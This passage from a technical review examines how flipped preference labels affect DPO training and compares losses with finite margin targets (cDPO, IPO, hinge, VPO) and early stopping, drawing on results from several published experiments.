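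Liang and colleagues write that a 10% increase in noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30%, but they don't mention that this happened only on the steep part of the curve, where more than 40% of the labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues leave the condition out of their own abstract too. At the error rates that seem plausible for HH-RLHF, a quarter or less, Gao and colleagues' results show a much smaller loss.

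A slow decline followed by a steep one is roughly what we would expect from a model that averages over many pairs. At 30% noise, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one, but at 45% they outnumber them only slightly. Im and Li prove a guarantee with a similar shape, though only for training that ends while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

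Gao and colleagues also tried stronger regularisation. Neither raising β nor raising the dropout rate (dropout randomly disables parts of the network during training) reduced the damage, and both sometimes made the results worse. The shared-margin case suggests that raising β did not help because it shrinks everything the model has learned, from right and wrong labels alike.

These experiments used a small model of an older design, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current models. They also compared flip rates, not lengths of training, so they show how much wrong labels harm a model but not whether the harm grows as training continues.

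### Whether longer training makes the damage worse

Luo and colleagues tested this more directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, for one epoch and for two, using LoRA and β = 0.01. The table shows win rates against DPO trained for two epochs on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model. Preference accuracy is measured on held-out pairs with their original labels. Each figure is an average of up to three runs.

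| Flip rate | Win rate, one epoch | Win rate, two epochs | Accuracy, one epoch | Accuracy, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 33.6% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 34.5% | 65.9% | 65.3% |

The second epoch improved the generated answers at every flip rate, so stopping after one would have been a mistake even with 30% of the labels flipped. But the improvement was smaller at that rate, at 8 points compared with 12 for clean labels, so the model trained on 30% flips fell further behind the clean-label model, from 11 points after one epoch to 16 after two.

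The accuracy results point more towards memorisation. The second epoch raised accuracy by 2 points with clean labels but lowered it by 0.9 and 0.6 points at flip rates of 20% and 30%. These drops are small, and accuracy is a doubtful guide here because after one epoch it was slightly higher with flipped labels than with clean ones, even though the answers were clearly worse. Two epochs of LoRA training are also a mild test, since the short run and the limited number of trainable weights make memorisation harder.

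The longer runs don't isolate the effect of wrong labels. In Kruzhilov's six-epoch run on HH-RLHF, the held-out loss rose late in training. This could be because the model memorised wrong labels, but overfitting can raise the loss even when every label is right.

A sharper test is whether the model's margins still distinguish flipped pairs from clean ones. In the worked example, flipped pairs stand out once the model has learned the shared pattern, then become harder to spot as it memorises them. With 20% of pairs flipped, *PLC-DPO* used each pair's margin to compute a score that ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unmodified one 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) followed 2,000 pairs through the first epoch at the same flip rate, using a method that gives less weight to pairs it treats as fragile. The flipped pairs' average weight drifted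 down relative to the clean pairs' and was 16.9% lower by the end of the epoch.

In the second epoch, when Luo and colleagues' model had already trained on every pair once, their method flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the clean ones. The model had therefore not yet memorised all the errors, or the two rates would have been about equal. But all three methods change the DPO loss in ways that tend to weaken the influence of suspicious pairs. This probably slows memorisation, so plain DPO could memorise the errors sooner.

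Liang and colleagues examined the losses of Llama-2-7B after one and two epochs of plain DPO on TL;DR, and concluded that DPO has trouble separating flipped pairs from clean ones. This could be because the model has memorised the errors, or because it has not yet learned the pattern well enough to contradict them. Their theory concerns the second possibility. If 60% of people favour one response in each pair and 30% of labels flip, the model's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimum to guarantee that a clean pair has a lower loss than a flipped one. Few models would be that close partway through training.

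The clearest late decline comes from training in rounds. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, trained the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for three rounds of one epoch each. After each round the model wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and Fu and Xue flipped a share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the results with the model before DPO:

| Flip rate | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 |
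|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |

With clean labels, the model improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, it improved in the second round and lost much or nearly all of that gain in the third. Fu and Xue attribute this to errors that accumulate as each round's model becomes the reference for the next. Changing the reference also resets the limit that contradictory labels place on the margin. At a 10% flip rate, a shared margin would stop at log 9, or 2.20, but each new round starts the margin at zero and allows another 2.20. A single long run against a fixed reference has no such reset, and it trains on the same wrong labels throughout, while each new round brings different ones.

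## Objectives that aim for a fixed improvement

Unlike plain DPO, conservative DPO, IPO and the hinge loss each set a finite target for the reward margin on a pair, and training stops increasing the margin once it reaches that target. This limits the error that a wrong label can cause. How much this helps depends on where the target is set and how much it also restricts learning from correct labels.

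### Three losses and their targets

Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers who developed DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive its loss from the assumption that each label is wrong with probability ε. If the model's confidence in a label is σ(m), the chance of observing that label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The natural loss would be the negative logarithm of this expression. cDPO uses an upper bound on it instead, which takes the logarithm of each part separately:

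−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This is the average DPO loss for a divided vote in which a share ε of voters opposes the label. cDPO in effect adds an imaginary minority to every pair, and the optimum has the same form as for a real one:

m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

The target is 2.20 for ε = 0.1, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the label, and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. The target exists only because of the upper bound. The original expression keeps falling as m grows, so minimising it directly would not limit the margin.

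Because −log σ(−m) equals m − log σ(m), the cDPO loss simplifies to −log σ(m) + εm. Smoothing the labels is therefore the same as adding a penalty of ε for each unit of margin. The push on a pair becomes σ(−m) − ε, which is DPO's push minus a constant, as Chowdhury and colleagues also show. cDPO's push is therefore smaller than DPO's at every margin, including at the first step, where it is 0.4 rather than 0.5 when ε = 0.1.

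Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) reaches a finite target by a different route. Azar and colleagues changed the objective so that the model maximises its chance of winning a comparison, minus the usual KL penalty. A chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so it cannot overwhelm the penalty as an infinite reward does. Let P(y) be the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from the distribution that supplied the training pairs. The best model reweights the reference model by exp(P(y)/β), which gives for any two responses:

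h = [P(y) − P(y′)]/β

The difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so h cannot exceed 1/β. If there are only two responses, equally common in the data, and everyone prefers the first, then P is 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second, because a response compared with itself wins half the time. The optimum is then h = 1/(2β).

Training data contain labels rather than values of P, but Azar and colleagues prove that a model can learn from the labels by regression. For two responses in a given order, the regression aims h at 1/β if the first one won and at 0 if it lost. Each training pair counts once in each order, so its loss is (h − 1/β)² + h². That sum is lowest halfway between the two aims, and apart from constants it equals:

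(h − 1/(2β))²

In terms of the reward margin, the target is m = 1/2 for every β.

The third loss is the hinge, max(0, 1 − m), which Chowdhury and colleagues take from the SLiC method. Its gradient has constant size until the margin m reaches 1, and is zero after that. SLiC's full loss also has a regularising term, and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes SLiC as a method without a reference model. The comparison here therefore covers only the shape of the hinge, not SLiC as published.

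| Loss | Target margin m | Target h at β = 0.1 | Push at m = 0 | Push at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 nats | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 5 nats | 1 | −5 |
| Hinge | 1 | 10 nats | 1 | 0 |

The targets can be compared between rows, but the sizes of the pushes cannot, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes the pushes without moving the target. At β = 0.1, cDPO stops when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response by about 3.5 billion, whereas IPO stops at a factor of 148. Setting cDPO's ε to 0.38 would give it the same target as IPO, and lowering IPO's β to 0.023 would raise its target to cDPO's 22 nats. An experiment that runs both methods at the same β therefore mostly compares a strict limit with a loose one.

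The last column shows how each objective treats a pair that has passed its target. Pairs often pass their targets because an update for one pair also moves the margins of others. cDPO and IPO reduce such a pair's margin, which lowers the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. The hinge loss applies no correction. IPO's correction is also proportional to the distance from the target, so a few pairs with extreme margins can dominate an update. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) criticises IPO for this. One of the losses it proposes, based on the Huber loss from statistics, also pulls margins towards a target but caps the strength of the pull.

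When several pairs share a response, the optimum may miss the targets for individual pairs. In Azar and colleagues' toy dataset, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *a* beats *c*. With β = 1, IPO aims for a difference of 1/2 in every pair, but the *a*–*c* difference has to equal the sum of the other two. The best compromise is 1/3 for *a*–*b* and *b*–*c*, and 2/3 for *a*–*c*. Starting from equal probabilities, this gives *a* about 45%, *b* 32% and *c* 23%, whereas DPO puts all the probability on *a*. In their runs, IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large, as intended.

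### What a target does to a wrong label

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 20 of which have flipped labels, cDPO with ε set to the true flip rate of 0.2 has a target margin of 1.39. If the model favours the better response in every pair by exactly that margin, the 80 clean pairs are at their target and contribute no gradient. Each flipped pair has a margin of −1.39 measured against its label, so it pushes the model towards the worse response with weight 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The entire gradient at this point comes from wrong labels. The target limits how strongly the model can learn any label, but it does not identify which labels are wrong.

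If all the pairs share one margin, the flipped pairs pull it down until the clean pairs, now below their target, push back equally hard. For cDPO that happens at 0.75, where the 80 clean pairs push with weight 0.12 each and the 20 flipped pairs with weight 0.48 each. The same calculation for the other losses gives:

| Loss | Shared margin with 20% flips | The same in nats at β = 0.1 | Limit for a flipped pair fitted separately |
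|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | 13.9 | none |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.39 |
| IPO | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1 | 10 | 1 |

IPO's squared loss averages the labels, so its optimal margin shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2q, where q is the flip rate, as Xu and colleagues also derive. With the hinge loss, the shared margin stays at 1 for any flip rate below one half, because the clean pairs outnumber the flipped ones and each pair's gradient has the same size.

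In this shared case, cDPO adjusts for the noise twice. The flipped labels already hold DPO's margin at 1.39, and cDPO then smooths those labels, which leaves the model only 68% confident. If the flips were accidents, the correct confidence would be close to 100%, so cDPO has moved the model further from it. The model still ranks the responses correctly, and the result is the same as running plain DPO with β raised from 0.1 to 0.18. Gao and colleagues found that raising β did not reduce the damage from noise, so there is little reason to expect this effect of cDPO to help.

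The case for cDPO is stronger when the model fits each pair separately. A developer who knows only that 20% of labels are wrong should be 80% confident in any one of them. cDPO trains the model to that confidence, while DPO keeps raising the model's confidence to 98% and beyond.

The earlier example, in which each margin has a shared part and a separate part, combines the two cases. With cDPO at ε = 0.2, the shared part levels off near 0.75. The flipped pairs' separate parts cancel it by about time 2.0, after which the model ranks those pairs as labelled. Plain DPO reached that point slightly later, at about 2.4, because its shared part had grown larger and took longer to cancel. cDPO therefore does not delay memorisation in this example.

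The fixed target limits how far memorisation goes. Every pair's margin eventually settles at 1.39 in the direction of its label, and the part shared across pairs ends at about 0.82. The model is then 80% confident in each wrong label and about 70% confident in the better response of a new pair. Under DPO, these figures were 98% and 97% at time 90, and both were still rising. The target reduces the model's confidence in the wrong labels, but it reduces its confidence in the better response of a new pair even more.

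Any benefit must come from making the errors smaller, for instance because a smaller change to one answer affects similar prompts less. But these limits still allow large errors. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 lets training multiply the odds of the wrong response by about a million. IPO limits this factor to 148, but it applies the same limit to correct labels.

### Whether training reaches the target

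A target has its full effect only if margins would otherwise pass it. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.04, the mean margin on held-out pairs stayed well below cDPO's target of 2.20 for ε = 0.1. Unless margins on the training pairs were much larger, cDPO would act at those settings mainly by weakening the push toward larger margins from the start of training. Both mean margins were above IPO's target of 0.5, so IPO would change the margin at which training ended.

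cDPO also approaches its target slowly. Under gradient flow with ε = 0.1, a pair takes about 20 units of time to reach a margin of 2, compared with 8 under DPO.

Xu and colleagues measured how closely real margins follow the theory. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA and set β to 0.1 for both DPO and IPO. After 2,000 steps in one run, DPO's margin had reached 1,540, while IPO's was fluctuating around its predicted value of 5. On three other datasets, DPO's margins ended at 465, 257 and 160, and IPO's at about 0, 8.5 and 1.1. With six other models, DPO's margins were between 204 and 629, while IPO's stayed near 5.

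IPO clearly prevented the large margins that DPO produced, but it did not reliably reach its target improvement. The size of DPO's margins is also surprising. If 1,540 is in nats, the reward margin was 154, which a single pair would take about e^154 units of time to reach under gradient flow. Adam's rescaling, large steps or updates shared between pairs must have made the margins much larger than the single-pair formula allows.

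Xu and colleagues' test of label smoothing is harder to interpret. They added it to SimPO, which has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. For ε = 0.05, the formula predicts that the margin will stop at 29, but they measured 832. Across five values of ε, the measured margins fell as ε rose but were between 21 and 36 times the predictions. They attribute the gap to interactions between preference pairs through shared weights, and regard the results as confirming a finite target.

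Another possible explanation is that the reported margin and the target are in different units. A gap of 832 nats per token is implausible, so the reported margin is probably a sum over all the tokens. For responses of 300 tokens, 832 nats would be less than 3 nats per token, about a tenth of the target. The loss would still be pushing the margin upwards, and larger values of ε would give smaller margins only because they weaken that push. The runs would then never have reached the target, so they could not show whether margins stop there.

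The same study compared the methods on IFEval, a benchmark that checks instruction following without a judge. The models were trained on UltraFeedback with its original labels. The table shows percentage scores averaged over five runs, with a supervised fine-tuning baseline in the first row.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
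| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| cDPO | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

cDPO and IPO scored lower than DPO on all three models. The differences are only one or two points, but DPO's gain over the baseline was no larger than that, and on Qwen and Ministral the losses with targets gave up nearly all of it. The methods mostly ran at default settings, so IPO may have done badly because a target of 5 nats was too strict for this task.

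By contrast, smoothing improved SimPO by 2.6 points on Ministral and by half a point or less on the other two. Xu and colleagues suggest that a frozen reference model already limits DPO's margins, so smoothing only removes useful signal. That conflicts with their own finding that DPO's margins run into the hundreds with a frozen reference. Still, the results show that smoothing can help one loss and hurt another on the same data.

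### When the reference model favours the other response

All three targets measure improvement over the reference model, so a model can reach them and still give the dispreferred response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 30 nats, and β = 0.1. cDPO with ε = 0.1 reaches its minimum loss for that pair after an improvement of 22 nats, with the dispreferred response still 8 nats ahead. The hinge loss reaches its minimum with that response 20 nats ahead, and IPO with it 25 nats ahead.

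*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows formally that if the reference model prefers the rejected response by more than 1/(2β), IPO's loss can be exactly zero while the trained model still ranks the pair against its label. The paper suggests that the target could instead depend on how the reference model ranks each pair.

Plain DPO has a milder version of the problem, which Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 3 nats. Training has narrowed that to 1 nat, so the margin is 2 and the gradient weight has dropped to 0.12, even though the model still favours the dispreferred response. With enough training, DPO will close the remaining gap, but a loss with a fixed target may never do so.

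Pairs in which the reference model favors the dispreferred response are common. Yuan and colleagues measured the reference margin, the log-odds that the reference model gives the preferred response over the dispreferred one, on UltraFeedback's training pairs. About 45% of the margins were negative, even with a reference model already trained by SimPO.

Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) addresses this by changing the baseline for those pairs. If the reference model already favours the preferred response, HyPO is identical to DPO. If the reference model favours the rejected response, HyPO treats the reference model as neutral and measures the margin from zero. In the example above, the margin becomes −1 and the push rises from 0.12 to 0.73. HyPO keeps DPO's logistic loss, so it sets no upper limit on the margin.

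In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B, HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response was the more likely one from 55.9% to 60.4%. Its answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO improved on DPO by a relative 41.2% on average across their main benchmarks, but that version also used a better reference model and a constant offset to strengthen the push. With Llama-3 models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. Removing both additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points, so changing the baseline accounts for a little over half of the gain.

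These gains assume that most labels are right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference model correctly disagrees with a wrong label, HyPO trains harder on the error than DPO would. A fixed relative target instead limits how far a wrong label can move the model, for the same reason that it can leave a bad ranking in place when the label is right. If the reference model favours the truly better response by 30 nats and the label is wrong, cDPO stops with the better response still 8 nats ahead.

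Which effect matters more depends on how often the reference model is right. Suppose it ranks the better response first in 60% of pairs, and 20% of labels flip at random. It then disagrees with 44% of the labels. Of those, 27% are wrong, compared with 14% of the labels it agrees with. Most of the labels it disagrees with are still correct, so pushing harder on them should help on balance. If the reference model is right in 80% of pairs, half of the labels it disagrees with are wrong. A better reference model therefore makes HyPO's extra push riskier on noisy data, although Yuan and colleagues found that a better reference improved their results on the ordinary labels.

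A reference model's likelihoods are also a poor guide to which response it would rate higher. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower values. At one nat per token, 30 extra tokens lower the log-probability by 30 nats. Some of the pairs that look wrongly ranked may differ mainly in length, and a model can produce better answers to a prompt without changing which of two particular long texts is more likely. The objection to relative targets is strongest for short responses of similar length, where the model will tend to give the more likely response.

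### Targets that vary between pairs

A single target also ignores differences between pairs. IPO uses a target margin of 1/2 for every pair. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this pushes the two responses too far apart when the true difference in reward is smaller than 1/2, and stops the model from learning the full difference when it is larger. cDPO has the same weakness because it uses one target confidence for every pair. A target of 90%, for example, is too high for a near-tie, even if the annotator made no mistake.

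Several methods adjust margins for each pair, but not all of them create a stopping point. SimPO subtracts a "target margin" γ inside the sigmoid. Applied to DPO's margin, this would give the loss −log σ(m − γ). The offset delays the weakening of the push, but the push is still 0.5 when m reaches γ and stays positive however far m grows. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of an offset used for Llama 2, which depended on how strongly annotators preferred one response. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) replaces a fixed margin like this with one that changes from pair to pair. If the new margin also enters as an offset, it redistributes the push between pairs but does not cap any pair's margin.

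Yuan and colleagues group Bounded-DPO (BDPO) with methods that bound or rebalance the influence of the dispreferred response. These methods address margins that grow mainly because the probability of the dispreferred response collapses. Despite its name, BDPO does not cap the margin itself, and choosing how large the margin should be is a separate problem.

Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO) does give each pair its own stopping point. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, start from the number of people who voted for each response. If v₁ people chose the first response and v₂ the second, they estimate the share who prefer the first as:

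θ = (v₁ + c)/(v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c acts like c extra votes for each side, which keeps the estimate close to 50% when there are few real votes. VDPO, their version of DPO, is cDPO with ε = 1 − θ for each pair, so its target is log(θ/(1 − θ)). VIPO, their version of IPO, multiplies IPO's target by 2θ − 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also describes a version of IPO for labels that express a degree of preference.

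The table applies these formulas with c = 1 to three examples from Cho and colleagues. They state IPO's target in terms of the reward margin, but the last column applies it to h, as Azar and colleagues do, which makes the ordinary IPO target m = 0.5.

| Votes | Estimated preference θ | VDPO target m | VIPO target m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 0.91 | 2.32 | 0.41 |
| 14 to 9 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
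| 15 to 14 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

DPO treats all three pairs identically. VDPO increases the first pair's reward margin about as much as cDPO would with ε = 0.1 and barely changes the near-tie's margin.

Cho and colleagues tested these losses on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which records votes on comments. They trained Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, then compared each model's answers with those it gave before preference training. A win rate below 50% means training made the answers worse.

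| Loss | Pythia, SHP prompts | Pythia, AlpacaFarm prompts | LLaMA, SHP prompts | LLaMA, AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 35.0% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.3 | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| IPO | 50.9% | 56.4% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| VDPO | 53.4% | 57.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| VIPO | 54.8% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 51.7% |

The LLaMA results are good evidence that a finite target can help with unaltered human labels. DPO made that model considerably worse, and cDPO with a target of 2.20 barely changed the outcome. Lowering the target to 0.85, by setting ε to 0.3, raised the win rate on AlpacaFarm from 35% to 52%. IPO, which also has a low target, did about as well. On Pythia, where DPO had improved the answers, both versions of cDPO did worse than DPO. A low target seems to have helped only where DPO had trained the model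 too far, and otherwise to have made the results somewhat worse.

The votes added less. On LLaMA, VDPO beat the better version of cDPO by about three points on each set of prompts, with reported standard deviations of about 1.6 and 2.2 points. VIPO and IPO were within a point of each other, but after correcting for answer length, VIPO had a clearer advantage on SHP prompts, at 47.6% against 42.5%. Most of the recovery on LLaMA therefore came from a low enough target, and a smaller part from fitting the target to each pair. On Pythia, VDPO's lead over DPO was about one point or less.

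VPO also needs vote counts, which most preference datasets lack. If every pair has a single vote, θ is the same for all of them, and VDPO becomes cDPO with a constant ε of c/(1 + 2c), or one third when c = 1. Vote counts help with ambiguous pairs and with isolated mistakes that other voters outweigh, but not with a bias that most voters share. If 101 of 110 people choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, VPO gives that pair one of its highest targets.

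## Ending the training run early

A developer can also keep the DPO loss unchanged and end the run before the margins grow large. This doesn't require an estimate of the flip rate, but it stops training on all pairs at the same time, whereas a finite target applies to each pair separately.

### What a stopping rule controls

The simplest rule is to fix the number of steps or epochs in advance. A developer can instead watch the average reward margin on the training pairs and stop at a chosen value, or test the model regularly on held-out data and keep the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Under any of these rules, some pairs will have large margins when the run ends, while the margins of others will hardly have changed. An average doesn't show that spread, which can be wide. In the HelpSteer3 run where Kruzhilov's model moved furthest, one held-out pair in twenty had a log-ratio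 difference more than four times the mean.

The earlier example of 100 pairs, 20 with flipped labels, shows how much depends on when training stops. Each margin has a part shared by all pairs and a part specific to that pair. The table gives the margins under plain DPO. For a flipped pair, a negative margin means that the model still ranks the two responses correctly, contrary to the label.

| Stopping time | New pair | Clean training pair | Flipped training pair | Average over training pairs |
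|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

At time 0.3, the model has learned most of what the pairs have in common and still ranks all 20 flipped pairs correctly. Training to completion with a finite target does not lead to this state. Under cDPO, for instance, every flipped pair in this example ends up ranked as labelled, though with a smaller margin than under DPO. Early stopping can therefore prevent memorisation that a finite target would only limit. However, the model's confidence on new pairs is only 80% at time 0.3, compared with 97% at time 90.

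The useful window for stopping is wide in this example. The model starts to rank the flipped pairs as labelled after more than 30 times the training time that the shared part takes to pass 1. A larger dataset would widen the window further.

Real datasets contain many patterns, and some are rare. If only ten pairs in a large dataset teach the model to admit uncertainty about drug doses, the model will learn this about as fast as it memorises individual errors. A run short enough to avoid memorising the errors may then also end before the model learns to admit uncertainty. Fisch and colleagues raise a similar objection based on their bag-of-words example.

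### Why a short run can tolerate flips

The idea of stopping training before a network fits wrong labels is older than DPO. In 2020, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak published a proof that gradient descent with early stopping is robust to label noise in overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the data.

Im and Li prove a related result for preference optimisation. In their simplified setting, a network turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and training adjusts only the final layer, which turns the embedding into probabilities for the next token. Each response is a single token. Half of the prompts call for one token and half for another, and each half's embeddings cluster around their own central direction, with a number γ describing how tightly.

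At the first update, every margin is zero, so every pair counts equally, and the weights move along the difference between the mean embedding of the prompts labelled one way and the mean embedding of those labelled the other way. Random flips at a rate of q mix the two groups and shrink this difference to 1 − 2q of its clean length, but on average its direction stays the same. With 20% flips, for example, 60% of the length remains. A finite sample of N pairs changes the direction somewhat, but this error shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

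As training goes on, pairs with different margins push with different strengths, and the boundary between the two predictions can turn. Im and Li limit how far it can turn in a given time. If the run ends soon enough, the boundary stays close to its first direction, which was nearly right. Their guarantee then holds for flip rates up to:

q ≤ 1/2 − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N/N)

C depends on the angle between the two clusters and on how far the boundary may turn. Within this range, with high probability, the model wrongly ranks at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))) of new pairs, which is tiny when d is large and the clusters are tight. Looser clusters or more flips require more pairs for training. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the required number grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2q)²), so raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% multiplies it by at least nine. As the flip rate nears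 50%, the expected error rises almost linearly towards one half. The same guarantee holds, with a small correction, when the labels are uncertain instead of flipped.

The exact conditions are very strict. In the full theorem, the angle 2φ between the clusters and the permitted turn δ must satisfy:

cos φ + 2√δ < γ/(5(γ + 2))

The right-hand side is always below 1/5, however tight the clusters are. The two central directions must therefore be at least 157° apart, nearly opposite, and δ must be below 0.01. The resulting time limit keeps every DPO margin below about 0.01. At β = 0.1, this means training widens the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses by less than about a tenth of a nat, and the model's confidence in a label rises from 50% to at most 50.25%.

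The theorem also requires far more data than any real preference dataset contains. Even for the most favourable angle and the tightest clusters, the bound on q is below zero until N exceeds about 10 million, and another condition, tan φ ≤ √(log N), raises the minimum to 26 billion. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, so the theorem is useful for understanding how tolerance grows with data and separation, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

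The theorem also gives no reason to prefer losses with a finite target. It covers DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, but at margins of 0.01 or less, IPO is far from its target of 0.5 and the hinge loss is far from its target of 1. For the hinge loss, the proof relies on training ending before any margin reaches the target, because until then the gradient with respect to the margin is constant and the decision boundary does not turn.

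The argument also holds only if labels are flipped at random. If annotators mislabel one kind of prompt more often than others, the errors bias the direction of training from the first update, and stopping sooner cannot correct that.

### Tests of DPO, IPO and the hinge loss

Im and Li first tested the predicted pattern on artificial data. They drew clustered 512-dimensional points, flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and trained a linear model for ten epochs with each of the three losses. They varied cluster tightness and used 200, 600 or 2,000 samples, repeating each setting 100 times. Accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates and faster near 50%, and tighter clusters or more samples delayed the decline.

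Im and Li then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's model-evaluation datasets. One tests for a "desire to remove safety precautions" and the other for a "willingness to make acausal trades", meaning bargains between parties that cannot communicate. The responses were at most six tokens long. They used 90% of each dataset for training and 10% for testing, flipped 0 to 50% of the training labels in steps of 5 percentage points, and ran two epochs at β = 0.1. Each result is an average over ten runs.

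The model's embeddings separated the two kinds of example much more clearly for acausal trades than for safety precautions, with distances between the two averages of 18.3 and 5.1. As the theory predicts, preference accuracy began its steady decline at a higher flip rate on acausal trades than on safety precautions. Separation also varied between models. On safety precautions it was 7.2 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 3.3 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and on both datasets the instruction-tuned model was the most robust and the smaller one the least. Im and Li suggest that developers measure separation before training and use a noise-aware loss if it is low.

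The study reports the same trends for all three losses and does not rank them, so it is not evidence that a finite target reduces the damage from flipped labels. Preference accuracy would also be a poor test of this, because it measures only whether a margin is positive, while a target limits how large the margin becomes. In the 100-pair example, DPO, cDPO, IPO and the hinge all rank a new pair correctly and differ only in the margin they give it.

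These runs also do not test early stopping. Every Llama run lasted two epochs, and its margins almost certainly went far beyond the 0.01 that the theorem covers. The results show that, at least for runs of this length, moderate random flips do little harm when the preference is clear and the responses are short.

### When further training stops helping

Researchers often set the length of a DPO run by convention. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, limited every run to at most one epoch and cited recent studies for the choice. Im and Li used two epochs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained for several epochs and evaluated the model after each. The table lists these studies with those from earlier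 sections that ran for longer or compared run lengths.

| Study | Flips added | Length of training | Effect of training for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 0 to 30% | one or two epochs | better answers at every flip rate |
| Fu and Xue | 0 to 50% | three rounds of one epoch | third round helped without flips, hurt with them |
| Im and Li | 0 to 50% | two epochs | not tested |
| Shi and colleagues | none | up to one epoch | worse answers in some runs |
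| Barla and colleagues | none | several epochs | better answers at first, then worse |
| Kruzhilov, on HH-RLHF | none | six epochs | held-out loss rose after the second |

Only Luo and colleagues, and Fu and Xue, varied both the flip rate and the amount of training. Shi and colleagues, and Barla and colleagues, found declines without adding flips, though their datasets surely contained some wrong labels. A model trained with DPO can therefore get worse with more training for reasons other than label noise. A late decline in a noisy run is evidence that the wrong labels contributed to it only if a run on cleaner labels declines less or later.

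Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. Their main public dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and converted the difference in score into a probability of winning.

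Larger gaps between the likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses did not reliably produce better answers. With DPO and IPO, runs with excessively large gaps could get worse after 1,000 steps. At 32 pairs per step, that is about half an epoch, so repeated passes over the same pairs were not the cause. The best results often came at intermediate likelihoods, not where the preferred response was most likely and the dispreferred one least likely.

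IPO declined even though its loss has a fixed target for the log-ratio difference. That target is 1/(2β), so at a small β training still pushes toward a very large gap. A finite target does not prevent over-training unless it is low enough, as Cho and colleagues' results with cDPO on LLaMA also suggested.

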